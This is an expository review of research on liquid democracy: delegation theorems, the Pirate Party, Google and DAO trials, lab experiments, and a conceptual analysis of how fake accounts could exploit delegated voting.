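Advocates expect delegation to improve decisions because it moves votes towards people who know more. Kahng and colleagues examine this claim in a model where a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Their example is a country choosing between two economic policies that it will judge by its GDP ten years later. A voter's competence is the probability that they would vote for the correct answer. Voters may delegate only to acquaintances who are at least a margin α more competent than they are. This rule favours liquid democracy, because nobody delegates to a less competent voter and no cycles can form.

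One proposed standard for delegation rules has two conditions. "Do no harm" requires that any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting shrink to zero as the electorate grows. "Positive gain" requires that, in some large electorates, the rule make a correct decision more likely by at least a fixed amount.

Delegation can make a group's decisions worse even when every delegate is more likely to be right than the voters they represent. Suppose that everyone in a town knows one local expert and nobody else. The expert is right 80% of the time, and everyone else two-thirds of the time. If they all delegate to the expert, the town is also right 80% of the time, whatever its size. If they all vote directly, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority is right about 90% of the time with 11 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 101.

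A more careful rule could bar people from delegating when they know only one expert. But Kahng and colleagues prove that no rule can meet both requirements if it is local, meaning that voters decide using only what they know about their own acquaintances. A rule that ever helps must make somebody delegate in some situation, for example when three of a voter's ten acquaintances are more competent. One can then construct an electorate in which a huge number of voters are in that situation and all know the same three experts. If each expert is right 60% of the time, all three are wrong 6.4% of the time, and the electorate is then wrong too. This chance of error stays the same as the electorate grows, while direct voting would almost always be right. Voters cannot avoid the problem because none of them can tell how many others are relying on the same three people.

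Kahng and colleagues propose a procedure called GreedyCap, which a central authority could run. It finds the voter whom the most people would accept as a delegate, gives that voter delegations up to a fixed limit, removes everyone involved, and repeats. It meets both requirements if no voter is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong, and if the limit rises with the number of voters n but more slowly than √(log n), which is only about 3.7 for a million voters and 4.6 for a billion. The theorem does not set the limit for an electorate of any particular size, but it suggests that delegates could carry only a handful of votes each, which would leave most of the work that delegation is meant to save.

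### The critics and the defence

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubt that people would delegate as the model assumes. A voter with a competence of 10% is 90% sure of the wrong answer, so somebody with a competence of 70% looks badly misinformed to that voter. Caragiannis and Micha therefore let voters delegate only to people who lean the same way and look more expert.

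Local rules then perform even worse. Suppose there are 100 followers who are right half the time, a guru who is right 55% of the time, and a crowd of partisans whose votes never change. If the correct side needs all 101 votes from the followers and guru to win, direct voting almost never succeeds, and the followers should all delegate to the guru. If it needs only 35 of those votes, direct voting succeeds 99.9% of the time, and delegating to the guru cuts this to 55%. The followers know the guru but not the partisans, so they cannot tell which case they are in. Letting half of them delegate fails in the first case and does no better than the guru in the second. Caragiannis and Micha prove that every local rule can fall short of the better of direct voting and full delegation by nearly 1/2 − α.

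Delegating to somebody less competent can help. Suppose that 50 of 101 voters are always wrong, 50 are right 99% of the time, and one is right 98% of the time. The last 51 can win only if they all vote correctly, which happens 59% of the time. If the 50 voters who are right 99% of the time delegate to the slightly worse one, the correct side wins 98% of the time. Sharing a delegate helps when a single mistake would lose the vote, but hurts when there are enough independent voters to outvote those who make mistakes.

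Their third result is that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard, even for a planner who knows everybody's competence and accepts a probability of success within 1/16 of the best possible. They ask why voters acting alone should be expected to find that set. But the result concerns worst-case networks, and voters can do better than direct voting without finding the best set.

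Butterworth and Booth (2022), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, respond to these criticisms and point out that Kahng and colleagues had themselves found a central cap that makes delegation at least as accurate as direct voting. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, try to do without a central planner. They drop the fixed network and let any voter delegate to any other, with probabilities that depend on competence. They prove that delegation meets both requirements with high probability if the largest voting weight grows more slowly than the electorate and delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of the electorate.

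Three delegation patterns satisfy these conditions. In the first, voters delegate with a fixed probability to a random voter who is more competent. In the second, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose delegates at random from the whole electorate. This helps because the people who keep their votes are more competent than average. In the third, everyone is equally likely to delegate and more likely to choose competent people. In the last two patterns, the largest voting weight is on the order of log n, which is about 14 for a million voters. The result holds even though Halpern and colleagues treat every vote in a cycle as a wrong answer.

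The two sets of theorems are compatible. Kahng and colleagues prove that every local rule does harm on some network, while Halpern and colleagues prove that harm is unlikely if delegations scatter in certain ways. In Halpern and colleagues' model, a voter's chance of being chosen depends only on competence, not fame. If half the electorate has heard of the same television economist, delegations may look more like those in the town with one expert.

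### Spreading the weight

Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, suggest that voters name several delegates they would accept, without ranking them. The system then chooses among them to keep the largest voting weight as small as possible. In their model of how people pick delegates, as the electorate grows, the largest weight with one choice per voter is doubly exponential (roughly an exponential of an exponential) in the largest weight with several. However, voters give up control over which of their acceptable delegates gets the vote, and the system needs a central computer that knows all the delegations.

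Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, explain the danger of concentrating votes using variance, a measure of how far a total tends to stray from its average. A delegate who carries w votes gets them all right or all wrong. If every delegate carries w votes, the typical deviation in the number of correct votes is √w times as large as with independent voters. The next table applies this to 9,999 votes held by delegates who are each right 60% of the time. In every row, an average of about 6,000 votes are correct, 1,000 more than a majority needs.

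| People casting the votes | Votes each carries | Typical deviation in correct votes | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1 | 49 | almost 100% |
| 99 | 101 | 492 | 98% |
| 9 | 1,111 | 1,633 | 73% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 4,898 | 60% |

If 9,999 people who are each right only 55% of the time voted directly, they would be almost certain to decide correctly, so replacing them with nine better-informed delegates would make a correct decision less likely.

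Chatterjee and colleagues look for networks in which local rules avoid this trap. They study a rule under which voters delegate only if they know enough people who are more competent, and then pick one of those people at random. The rule does no harm in networks where everybody knows everybody, or where people have equal numbers of randomly chosen acquaintances. They prove similar results for networks where nobody knows too many people, or where everybody knows at least a fair number. In all these networks, no small group of voters is far better connected than the rest.

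They also prove a stronger form of positive gain, which covers all electorates of a given kind, not just some. It applies when average competence is slightly below one half and enough people delegate. For example, if the average is 49%, direct voting in a large electorate nearly always fails. If half the voters delegate to people whose competence is at least 10 percentage points higher, the expected share of correct votes rises to at least 54%, and the electorate is nearly always right.

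One of their safety guarantees is less impressive. If fewer than about √n of the n voters delegate, and nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1, no delegation rule can do much harm. Chance alone moves the number of correct votes by an amount on the order of √n, so a much smaller number of delegations rarely changes the result. For the same reason, those delegations rarely improve it.

Spreading the weight is not enough if the delegates tend to make the same mistakes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study voters who delegate before public news, such as a security audit, makes some people more reliable and others less. They prove that choosing delegates by their average competence can do harm in this setting. Suppose 9,000 of a DAO's 10,000 members are right 60% of the time whatever the audit report says. The other 1,000 are specialists,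 who are right 90% of the time if the report is accurate and 40% of the time if it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally likely, the specialists' average is 65%, so everyone else delegates to them, and each specialist carries about ten votes. An accurate report leads the DAO to the right answer, but a misleading one almost certainly leads it to the wrong answer. Direct voting would have been right in both cases. Under the safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose, voters delegate only to people who would be more reliable than themselves whatever the news.

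Many political questions have no correct answer, so models of them test whether delegation represents people's views. In Green-Armytage's model, a voter's position is a point on a line, and their vote expresses it imprecisely. Voters reduce this error when they delegate to somebody whose vote would come closer to their position. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) shows a limit to the benefit by simulating delegation by people who would otherwise abstain. Delegation to individuals changed the accuracy of results by a median of 0% in data on participatory budgeting, and lowered it by 3% in data on 34 policy questions. Such delegation can only restore accuracy lost to abstention, so it has little to restore where abstainers hold much the same views as everybody else.

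### Who the models count

All of this work takes the list of voters as given. Kahng and colleagues number the voters from 1 to n, and each has their own competence and makes their own mistakes. In Gilbert and colleagues' model, the weights of the people who cast votes must add up to n. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, voters may know their acquaintances only by pseudonyms, but they know which of them are more competent. The model assumes that two pseudonyms belong to two people, which voters cannot check.

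The theorems depend on each person having only one account, because mistakes cancel out only if different people make them. In the town with one expert, 101 people voting directly are right more than 99.9% of the time. If one resident who is right two times in three holds 51 of the 101 accounts, that resident decides every vote and the town is right only two times in three. Even the strictest cap on delegation would not prevent this, because nobody has delegated anything and each account has a voting weight of one. A cap of ten votes per delegate also lets somebody with five accounts cast 50 votes. The method of Gölz and colleagues has the same weakness, since dividing votes evenly between two acceptable delegates does not spread power if both accounts belong to the same person.

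## What trials of liquid democracy found

The theorems assume a given list of voters, but the organisers of a real vote have to draw one up. In the main trials, a political party used its membership, Google used its staff database, and researchers used the people they recruited, while DAOs accept whoever holds their tokens. Nobody designed these trials to measure fake accounts, so the lack of reported fakes is weak evidence that there were none.

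### The German Pirate Party

The largest trial took place in the German Pirate Party, which adopted the LiquidFeedback software in May 2010 to find out what its members thought. Any member could make a proposal, which went to a vote if enough others supported it. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed daily copies of the database from August 2010 to November 2013. The database held 13,836 accounts, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations.

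Most voters received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" received a great many. Only 38 people ever voted with more than 100 delegations. This inequality grew over time. Early on, the network looked more like groups of friends who trusted each other, but mutual delegations became rarer as ordinary members increasingly delegated to super-voters who did not delegate back.

Members seem to have chosen delegates more for how active they were than for shared views. The median delegate had voted 64 times, compared with 8 for all voters. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

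To see how much delegation mattered, Kling and colleagues recalculated every result without the delegated votes, and 84.9% stayed the same. This treats everyone who delegated as an abstainer. Some of them would have voted themselves if they could not delegate, so the recalculation does not show what a direct vote would have decided.

Super-voters could often have decided a vote alone, but they reversed the result only about a third of the time. They approved more proposals than other members and voted with the majority more often. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure was the reason, since votes were public and a "no" from a super-voter could defeat a proposal.

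This mattered because members became more critical with experience. They approved about 80% of proposals in their first votes but fewer than half after they had voted many times. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that proposals typically needed. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilising effect. It could also mean that a few delegates kept passing proposals that the most experienced members, voting directly, would have rejected.

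Many members came to the more critical view. After a party congress in 2011, critics questioned whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many users stopped logging in. In the philosophy thesis *Liquid Representation*, Voorbergen (2024) writes that use also declined because the results were mostly advisory and the party's board often refused to accept them. The party gave up the system around 2015.

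### Pseudonyms, real names and checkable votes

Accounts belonged to party members, so an outsider could not simply create several. Getting a second account would presumably have required a second membership or help from someone who managed registration. Kling and colleagues do not report a search for duplicate accounts. The voting records alone could hardly have shown whether any existed, because they identified voters only by pseudonym.

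The party argued over whether participants should have to use their real names. A secret ballot would not easily have settled this, because delegators need to see how delegates use their votes, and LiquidFeedback recorded every vote publicly for that reason. The program's developers had a second reason for publishing votes. In The Liquid Democracy Journal, which covers their work, the editors argue that participants cannot verify an electronic vote unless the system publishes each person's ballot. They write that "systems which are not verifiable by the participants are never democratic", though they accept that some elections need to stay secret.

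Publishing ballots under pseudonyms lets members check that their votes were counted, but not that every ballot came from a real person. If 200 members of a local branch vote and an administrator adds ballots from ten invented members, the published list has 210 entries. Every real member can find their own ballot, and anyone can confirm that the totals match the list. To notice the fraud, members would have to know how many people really voted or be able to connect each pseudonym with a person.

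Real names would make the fraud much easier to spot, because members could ask who the ten strangers were. But real names would also put every member's political opinions on a public record that an employer could read, and would let a vote buyer check that the seller had kept the bargain.

A party can compromise by having a trusted official keep a private list of which member uses which pseudonym. Members then keep their privacy, but they can't check the official's work. The official acts as the trusted agency that Douceur argued is necessary, and in a political party may belong to one of the factions in the vote.

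### Google's snack votes

*Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) describes a system that a few Google engineers built on the company's internal social network. They avoided this dispute because the network's accounts matched the staff database, so each belonged to an employee under a real name.

From March 2012 to February 2015, about 15,000 employees cast more than 87,000 votes on 370 issues. Over 73,000 of the votes were about food. Employees also voted on T-shirt designs, logos for a volunteering programme and Java coding standards.

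Employees could delegate their votes by category, such as food or events. The designers followed a "golden rule" that delegators must be able to see how their votes are used, and made all votes visible to all staff. When a delegate voted, everyone who had delegated to them got a message and could override the vote. Delegates who did not want to trigger these messages could cast a personal vote that counted only once.

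Only 3.6% of the votes, about 3,100, were delegated. Hardt and Lopes consider this significant because almost all the users were new to the idea. At the end of the period, 355 delegations were in force, too few for much voting weight to build up. The paper does not measure how evenly they were spread.

The best example of delegation comes from a snack fair in September 2013, where almost 4,600 employees chose the contents of the office kitchens. A vegan employee advertised his expertise on a mailing list, and 14 people delegated their votes to him. They had good reason to, but because they were relying on a shared diet, the example is weak evidence that delegation finds the right answer.

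Fake accounts were close to impossible in the trial, and there was little reason to create any. The trial therefore shows that an organisation with a reliable list of its members can run liquid democracy without any further identity check. It did not test votes with high stakes or open registration. Hardt and Lopes suggest that on public social networks, where an email address may be enough to open an account, invitation-only groups could do their own checks.

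### Do people delegate too much?

Google's staff voted on snacks, a choice with no correct answer, so their votes can't show whether delegation helps a group find one. To test that, researchers need questions with correct answers.

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments. In the first, 300 people, mostly students, joined video sessions and voted in groups of five or fifteen on whether a prize was in a green or a purple box. Each person received a hint and was told how reliable it was. One in five was an expert, whose hint was right 70% of the time. The others had hints that were right 50% to 70% of the time, and could vote or delegate to an expert whom the computer picked at random. Everyone earned more if the group chose the right box.

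The theory says that people should delegate sparingly. The table shows the predictions for this experiment.

| Group | Who should delegate | Share of non-experts | Chance of a correct decision | Chance if everybody votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with one expert | those with hints below 54.3% | 22% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 15, with three experts | those with hints below 53.2% | 16% | 84.3% | 83.2% |

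If all four non-experts in a group of five delegate, the expert decides alone and the group is right only 70% of the time. Delegating well adds little here because the experts are only moderately better than the others. With an expert who was right 90% of the time, the best pattern of delegation would improve the group's chances of being right by about 14% over majority voting.

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. Even among those whose hints were at least 65% reliable, 37% delegated in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen.

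Mooers and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, each with groups of five and groups of fifteen. In three of these four cases, liquid democracy did worse than majority voting. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the two rules gave the same result more than 70% of the time. They therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions by drawing participants at random from their data, and compared the rules only where the results differed. Majority voting was right more often in 70% of the repetitions with groups of five and in 67% of those with groups of fifteen.

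Other participants could abstain but not delegate. They abstained about as often as the theory recommends, and their groups did as well as majority voting or slightly better. Like delegating, abstaining removes the weakest votes, but it strengthens everyone who still votes instead of adding weight to one person.

Mooers and colleagues think this difference explains the excess. Somebody with a 60% hint sees that an expert has a 70% hint and delegates to them. That would be right if only the two of them were involved, but the person forgets that others are making the same comparison and that the group loses an independent opinion each time someone delegates.

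The second experiment left out exact percentages because they might encourage this mistake. The researchers recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them 300 moving dots for one second. Most of the dots moved at random, and participants judged whether the rest were drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best in recent rounds. In groups of 5, 15 and 125, participants delegated far more often than others abstained. They also overrated the experts, believing they were right about 71% of the time when the true figure was 63% or less. Majority voting again did better than delegation, in 87% of the simulated repetitions for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for the group of 125.

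### Choosing delegates by name

An experiment in which group members already knew each other gave more encouraging results. In *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, Revel, Halpern and colleagues tested 101 people in spring 2022, in six groups of 11 to 32. The groups met in Morocco, the United States, France and the Netherlands. Participants faced five tasks: recognising landmarks, matching theme music to films, explaining English idioms, predicting sports results and following a ball hidden under cups. For each task, they could answer the questions themselves or delegate to a named member of their group. At the end, they also had to answer the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare their knowledge with that of their delegates.

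People who knew less about a task were more likely to delegate it, and on average they chose people who knew more than they did. Halpern and colleagues' theorems about the accuracy of delegation assume that people delegate in this way.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment with the boxes, too, people with weaker information delegated more. Revel and colleagues mainly asked whether votes move towards better-informed people, while Mooers and colleagues asked whether the group then decides better. Mooers and colleagues report that a later journal article by the Revel team found that liquid democracy did not produce a significantly higher share of correct answers than majority voting.

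Group size does not explain the difference in tone, since groups of fifteen fall within the range that Revel and colleagues tested. A lack of financial incentive probably does not explain the excessive delegation either, because Mooers and colleagues paid participants for correct group decisions.

The tasks probably matter more. Most people know whether they recognise film music, but few can judge how well they see drifting dots. In the dot experiment, a person's accuracy barely predicted whether they would vote or delegate. The choice of delegates also matters. In the groups of five, all delegated votes went to a single expert, while participants in the Revel experiment could pick anybody in the group, so the votes could spread out.

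Fake accounts were not a realistic danger in the Revel experiment, because participants gave their names and chose delegates from people they knew. Revel and colleagues say that such a study could not be run anonymously online, since liquid democracy depends on existing social ties. The students in the first Mooers experiment came from a university's list of volunteers and took part in live sessions. Only the dot experiment left much room for duplicates, because someone with two Mechanical Turk accounts might have joined twice. That person could have earned a second payment but could not have steered delegations to a friend, because the computer assigned them. None of these experiments studied the effects of duplicates.

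### Delegation in DAOs

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) provide the most data on delegation with money at stake. In a DAO, a token holder can assign the voting power of their tokens to another blockchain address and take it back. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 250,000 votes on 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs, according to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a review of the evidence.

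Hall and Miyazaki found that small token holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, and that more delegations went to people who voted more often. This suggests that holders paid some attention to what delegates did. When a DAO gained an online hub for coordinating delegation, both delegation and voting increased. Participation still stayed fairly low among both voters and delegates, so holders who delegated once and forgot about it often had no vote cast for them.

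*Resilient Liquid Democracy* cites several studies finding that a small number of delegates control the vast majority of voting power in DAOs. It also reports that lobbying markets openly sell delegated voting power on Arbitrum, one proposal at a time.

Anyone can open any number of addresses, so fake and duplicate accounts are possible in every DAO. Under token-weighted voting they add no votes, but they can distort the data. If one person divides 10,000 tokens among 100 addresses and delegates them all to another address they own, a researcher who counts addresses will see 100 small holders who trust the same delegate. The finding that small holders delegate more is therefore strictly a finding about addresses with small balances. Austgen and colleagues pointed out that large owners can also hide behind several addresses, so the true concentration may be higher than the studies report.

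### Do long chains concentrate power?

Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, argue that letting delegates pass votes on tends to limit the concentration of votes, which critics often blame on this rule. Their argument rests on a probability model, with no new data on delegations. Nitsche also co-wrote a book on the principles behind LiquidFeedback.

In LiquidFeedback, members who vote on an issue suspend their delegation for that issue. Suppose that every member votes directly with probability p. A vote that starts d steps away from a delegate reaches her only if the voter and everybody in between fail to vote, which has probability (1 − p)^d. When she votes, the number of votes she can expect to cast is

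1 + Σ(1 − p)^d,

where the sum runs over everyone whose delegation could reach her. The table applies the formula to a delegate with 100 people behind her. In the middle column they all delegate to her directly, and in the last column they form a single chain.

| Chance that a member votes directly | Expected votes, 100 direct delegations | Expected votes, chain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 64 |
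| 10% | 91 | 10 |
| 50% | 51 | 2 |

Grossi and Nitsche conclude that lasting power comes mostly from direct delegations rather than long chains. They warn that limiting how votes are passed along could backfire, because people would delegate directly to those they expect to vote, giving these delegates more dependable voting power.

How well this model describes a real party depends on how often members vote. In the Pirate Party, the typical member who delegated had voted on 42 of the 3,565 issues, or about one in 85. At that rate, a vote three steps away from a delegate would still reach her 96% of the time. This rate understates how often members who joined late voted, but even if members voted on one issue in ten, the vote would arrive 73% of the time. The model also assumes that all members are equally likely to vote. It does fit Kling and colleagues' finding that the party's network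 came to consist largely of ordinary members attached to super-voters, which is the pattern in which delegates' weight lasts.

### Hiding delegations until the count

Delegations may also become concentrated because voters can see who is already popular. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes hiding delegations while people are choosing. Voters post encrypted ballots, and after the deadline a committee releases the keys, which makes everything public and lets anyone check the count. Voters can also name backup delegates and include their own vote in case none of their delegates votes.

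Nobody has yet run such a system on a large scale, so the paper simulates one. It uses ballots from the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend a public budget and 222 of them were surveyed. The simulation assumes that the less expert half delegate to people in the most expert tenth and prefer delegates who resemble them in age, district and politics. When delegations are visible, popular delegates also attract more support, and a parameter sets the strength of this herding. The next table shows the results with hidden delegations and with the strongest herding the researchers consider plausible. Lost votes are those left uncounted when the most popular 30% of delegates fail to vote.

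| | Hidden delegations | Visible delegations, strong herding |
|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegations | 14% | 64% |
| Votes lost if voters name one delegate | 30% | 51% |
| Votes lost with backup delegates | 21% | 42% |
| Votes lost with backup delegates and a ballot of one's own | about 3% | about 3% |

The first row is less informative than it looks because the simulation assumes that people herd only when they can see delegations. Randomised experiments on other websites have shown that visible popularity attracts more support, but nobody has measured the strength of herding in a delegation network. The Pirate Party published its delegations and its super-voters grew, which fits the herding theory but could also have happened because a few members were well known.

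The drop to 3% in the last row comes from the reserve ballots and does not depend on herding, so it would occur with public delegations too. If every voter whose delegates fail has a ballot in reserve, the only votes lost are those of the missing delegates. But this requires all delegators to fill in a ballot, which is part of the work that delegation is meant to save them. If nobody did, about 21% of the votes would be lost on Aarau's data, the same as with backup delegates alone.

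Hiding delegations gives some protection against vote buying. A voter can send a buyer proof of an encrypted ballot and then replace it before the deadline, and the buyer can't tell whether the choice has changed. The protection ends when the ballots become public, so a buyer who pays afterwards can check the seller's final ballot. A buyer can also insist that the seller post only one ballot.

The simulation contains no fake accounts, because its voters are people who took part in a real town's vote. The proposed system would start from a published list of eligible addresses, and someone would have to make sure that each address belonged to a different person. If a few fake accounts got onto the list, their delegations would stay hidden until the deadline, like everyone else's.

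## What fake accounts do to delegated voting

In the ten-member vote, C cast four votes for the motion and four members voted against it, so the vote was tied. Suppose D registers an invented eleventh member, K, who delegates to C. C now casts five votes, and the motion passes by 5 to 4. As *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) points out, a single deciding vote could always belong to a fake voter.

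If K had voted yes directly, the result would have been the same. A fake delegator adds one vote, however long the chain it joins, so fifty of them add fifty votes, as in an ordinary ballot. A quadratic vote with equal budgets is more vulnerable to fake accounts, because each one can put ten votes behind one question. But delegation lets fake accounts help whoever controls them without voting, and lets them influence how real people use their own votes.

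### Fakes that never vote

In ordinary ballots, an attacker with fifty fake accounts has to cast fifty votes on every question, which would have meant 178,250 votes on the 3,565 issues in the Pirate Party's system. In a liquid democracy, the attacker sets up fifty delegations once. This saves little effort, since software could cast the votes, but it makes the fakes much harder to detect. Fifty accounts that agree on thousands of issues leave a conspicuous record, which the attacker almost entirely avoids if the accounts never vote. Such accounts also look normal, because the typical party member who delegated rarely voted.

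Fakes are more dependable than real delegators. In Grossi and Nitsche's model, a chain of 100 members who each vote directly 10% of the time was worth about 10 votes to a delegate, while a chain of 100 fakes that always delegate gives her 101 every time. An attacker can therefore hide fakes behind each other without losing votes. If 45 fakes delegate to five others, and those five delegate to C, she has only five direct supporters but gains 50 votes.

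The intermediaries can also be real voters. If K delegates to A, K's vote travels through B to C, and K never appears among C's direct delegators. This gives the attacker cover, but the attacker no longer controls the vote. If B votes no, A's and K's votes also count as no, and the motion fails by 7 to 2.

C may not know that fake accounts have delegated to her, because the counting rules don't require her to accept a delegation. Organisers who find fifty fake accounts delegating to her cannot tell from the delegations alone whether she, a supporter, or a rival trying to discredit her created them.

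### Fake popularity

Fake delegators can also attract real ones. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* models herding by multiplying a delegate's appeal by (1 + c)^h, where c is the number of delegations she visibly has and h is the strength of herding. The simulation contains no fake accounts, but under this formula fake delegations could raise c and make the delegate more appealing to real voters.

Suppose ten delegates are equally appealing, and an attacker gives one of them nine fake delegations before anyone else has chosen a delegate. The table shows the effect on the first real voter to delegate.

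| Herding strength h | Appeal compared with each rival | Chance of getting the first real delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 18% |
| 1 | 10 times | 53% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 78% |

When h is 1, the 53% is also the delegate's average share of all later delegations. If 100 real voters then delegate, she can expect about 53 of them to choose her, compared with 10 without the fakes, so the nine fakes gain her about 43 real votes. She keeps those votes even if the organisers later remove the fakes.

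Nobody has measured h for delegations, so the true effect could lie anywhere in the table. The researchers take their range from comparable networks. A study of 47 online social networks found exponents between roughly 0 and 1.5, with 70% of the networks below 1. People may react differently to delegations than to followers or "likes". Many Pirates came to distrust super-voters, and a sudden crowd of unknown supporters might discourage further delegations.

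Hiding delegations until the count prevents voters from seeing how much support each delegate has. A delegate can still boast about her support, but she cannot prove it before the deadline. The protection is weaker when votes are frequent, because the delegations published after one vote show who was popular just before the next, and they include delegations from fake accounts.

### Caps on a delegate's weight

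Limits on a delegate's votes, such as Kahng and colleagues' GreedyCap, apply to accounts, so a person with several accounts can exceed them.

Suppose a popular member has 1,000 followers and the limit is ten delegated votes. With one account, she casts 11 votes, including her own. If she opens 99 more accounts and the followers spread themselves evenly among all 100, she casts 1,100 votes, of which 1,000 come from the followers and 100 from the accounts. Without a cap or fake accounts, she would have cast 1,001. At the American price for getting past a text-message check, the extra accounts cost about $26. Like square-root voting, the cap restrains only people who don't split their voting power among several accounts.

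Her followers have to find her other accounts. She can tell them which ones are hers, if they are willing to help her get round the rule, or she can present each account as a different person with its own name. A system that sends surplus votes to each voter's next choice would make this easier, since followers would only need to list her accounts one after another.

An identity check would remove the 99 fakes, leaving her the harder task of finding 99 real allies who each collect ten votes and follow her lead. Any of them could change their mind. Neither the cap nor the check prevents such collusion.

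Splitting delegated votes among fake accounts also hides their concentration from anyone checking the public record against Halpern and colleagues' condition for accuracy, because no account carries more than ten delegated votes.

### Fakes that collect real votes

A fake account can also act as a delegate and may gain many votes that way. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar, 2024) models this with a group choosing between options A and B, where some members vote and the rest delegate. Each voter prefers A with the same probability p, which is above one half. Delegators see only blockchain addresses and know nothing about the voters behind them, so each picks one at random. A wallet with almost no tokens is therefore as likely to receive a delegation as one with many.

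If there are 100 honest accounts and 900 fake ones, about 90% of the delegated votes go to the fakes. Suppose the 100 honest voters hold ten tokens each, 2,000 delegators hold one token each, and an attacker holds ten. With one wallet, the attacker can expect about 20 delegated tokens and casts 1% of all votes. With the same ten tokens spread over 900 wallets, the attacker can expect 1,800 delegated tokens and casts 60%.

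With enough wallets, the attacker captures almost every delegated vote and, if enough votes are delegated, decides the outcome alone. The probability that A wins then falls to p, the lowest value possible in the model. If p is 60%, 101 voters with equal weight choose A about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single decisive voter. Even 60% is a high estimate, because it assumes that the attacker is as likely as anyone else to prefer A.

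Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a blockchain that cannot prevent Sybil attacks should prohibit delegation. Without fake accounts, they favor delegation in groups dominated by one large holder, because it can dilute that holder's majority. In one of their examples, three voters hold 1, 2 and 4 tokens, so the largest holder decides alone. Two delegators then each delegate one token to a voter chosen at random. The largest holder loses the majority if both tokens go to others, which happens 44% of the time. That chance falls to 11% if the holder splits the four tokens among four wallets, and to 0.04% with 98 wallets.

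The assumption that delegators choose at random makes the attack look easier than it probably is. Pirate Party members chose active delegates, and a new wallet has no voting record. If only one in ten of the 2,000 delegators chose at random and the rest picked people they knew, the attacker with 900 wallets would cast about 6% of the votes instead of 60%. That 6% is still six times the share of an honest holder with the same tokens.

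An attacker could also give a few fake accounts good voting records and use them to win votes from people who check a delegate's record. This takes longer but needs fewer accounts. A real delegate who betrays her supporters loses her reputation along with their votes, while an attacker can abandon the fake account and start again under another name.

Three of the four defences that Gersbach and colleagues list aim to stop attackers from preparing wallets in time. A DAO can count only the balances that wallets held before it announced the vote, or require owners to have held their tokens for a certain period. Project Catalyst, a funding programme on the Cardano blockchain, closes registration before it reveals the exact voting rules. An attacker who prepares well ahead can get past the first two defences and may guess the rules in the third. The fourth defence, linking every wallet to a unique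 identity, addresses the underlying problem that one person can control many wallets.

### Hostile voters who always turn up

Random delegation is dangerous even without tokens. In *Risky Vote Delegation* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2022), each account has one vote. Honest members find voting burdensome and may delegate to someone at random, while a hostile minority always votes. The minority could be real people or fake accounts, since both would behave the same way in the model.

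In simulations with few hostile voters, delegation protects the honest majority better than ordinary voting does. If there are very many hostile voters, the honest side loses under both rules. For numbers in between, ordinary voting succeeds and delegation fails with probability one.

Delegation can help fake accounts because it gives honest members an excuse not to vote. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members and 200 hostile accounts. If members cannot delegate, perhaps 250 honest members vote and win by 250 to 200. If they can delegate, perhaps only 100 vote and the other 900 delegate. Hostile accounts then make up two thirds of those voting, so they receive about 600 of the delegated votes and win by 800 to 400. If every honest member delegates, only hostile accounts remain to receive the votes. Members who neither vote nor delegate do not add votes to the hostile side.

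### When votes follow tokens

Under token-weighted voting, fake delegators add no weight because an empty wallet has nothing to delegate, but the system gives up one person, one vote. DuPont (2023), in *New Online Communities*, cites an analysis of 50 DAOs in which the largest voter held 35% of the voting power and the top three held 63%.

Token weighting does not stop fake delegates from collecting real votes. In the example with 900 wallets, the attacker gained no voting power by splitting the ten tokens. The extra votes came from the 2,000 delegators, who chose among accounts. An attacker can also fake popularity if a website shows how many wallets support each delegate, because one token divided among 1,000 wallets looks like 1,000 supporters. Showing only the number of delegated tokens avoids this problem but hides whether the support comes from one rich owner or many small ones.

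### Could delegations expose fakes?

Some people think delegation could help defend against fake accounts. Ford's 2002 draft based delegation on real trust between people, and a record of who trusts whom might help to expose fakes. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other but cannot make real people trust them, so the fakes should form a cluster with few links to everybody else. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), a paper on computers that train a shared model without a central server, calls links between fake and honest members "attack edges". The fewer there are, the easier it is to cut off the cluster.

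In a liquid democracy, the strength of this argument depends on who creates the link. An attacker has to persuade a real member to delegate to a fake, but can freely make fakes delegate to real members. The fifty fakes behind C have fifty attack edges, and the attacker could have made 500. If a system ignored such links and counted only accounts that a real member has delegated to, it would exclude most honest members along with the fakes, because most voters in the Pirate Party received no delegations.

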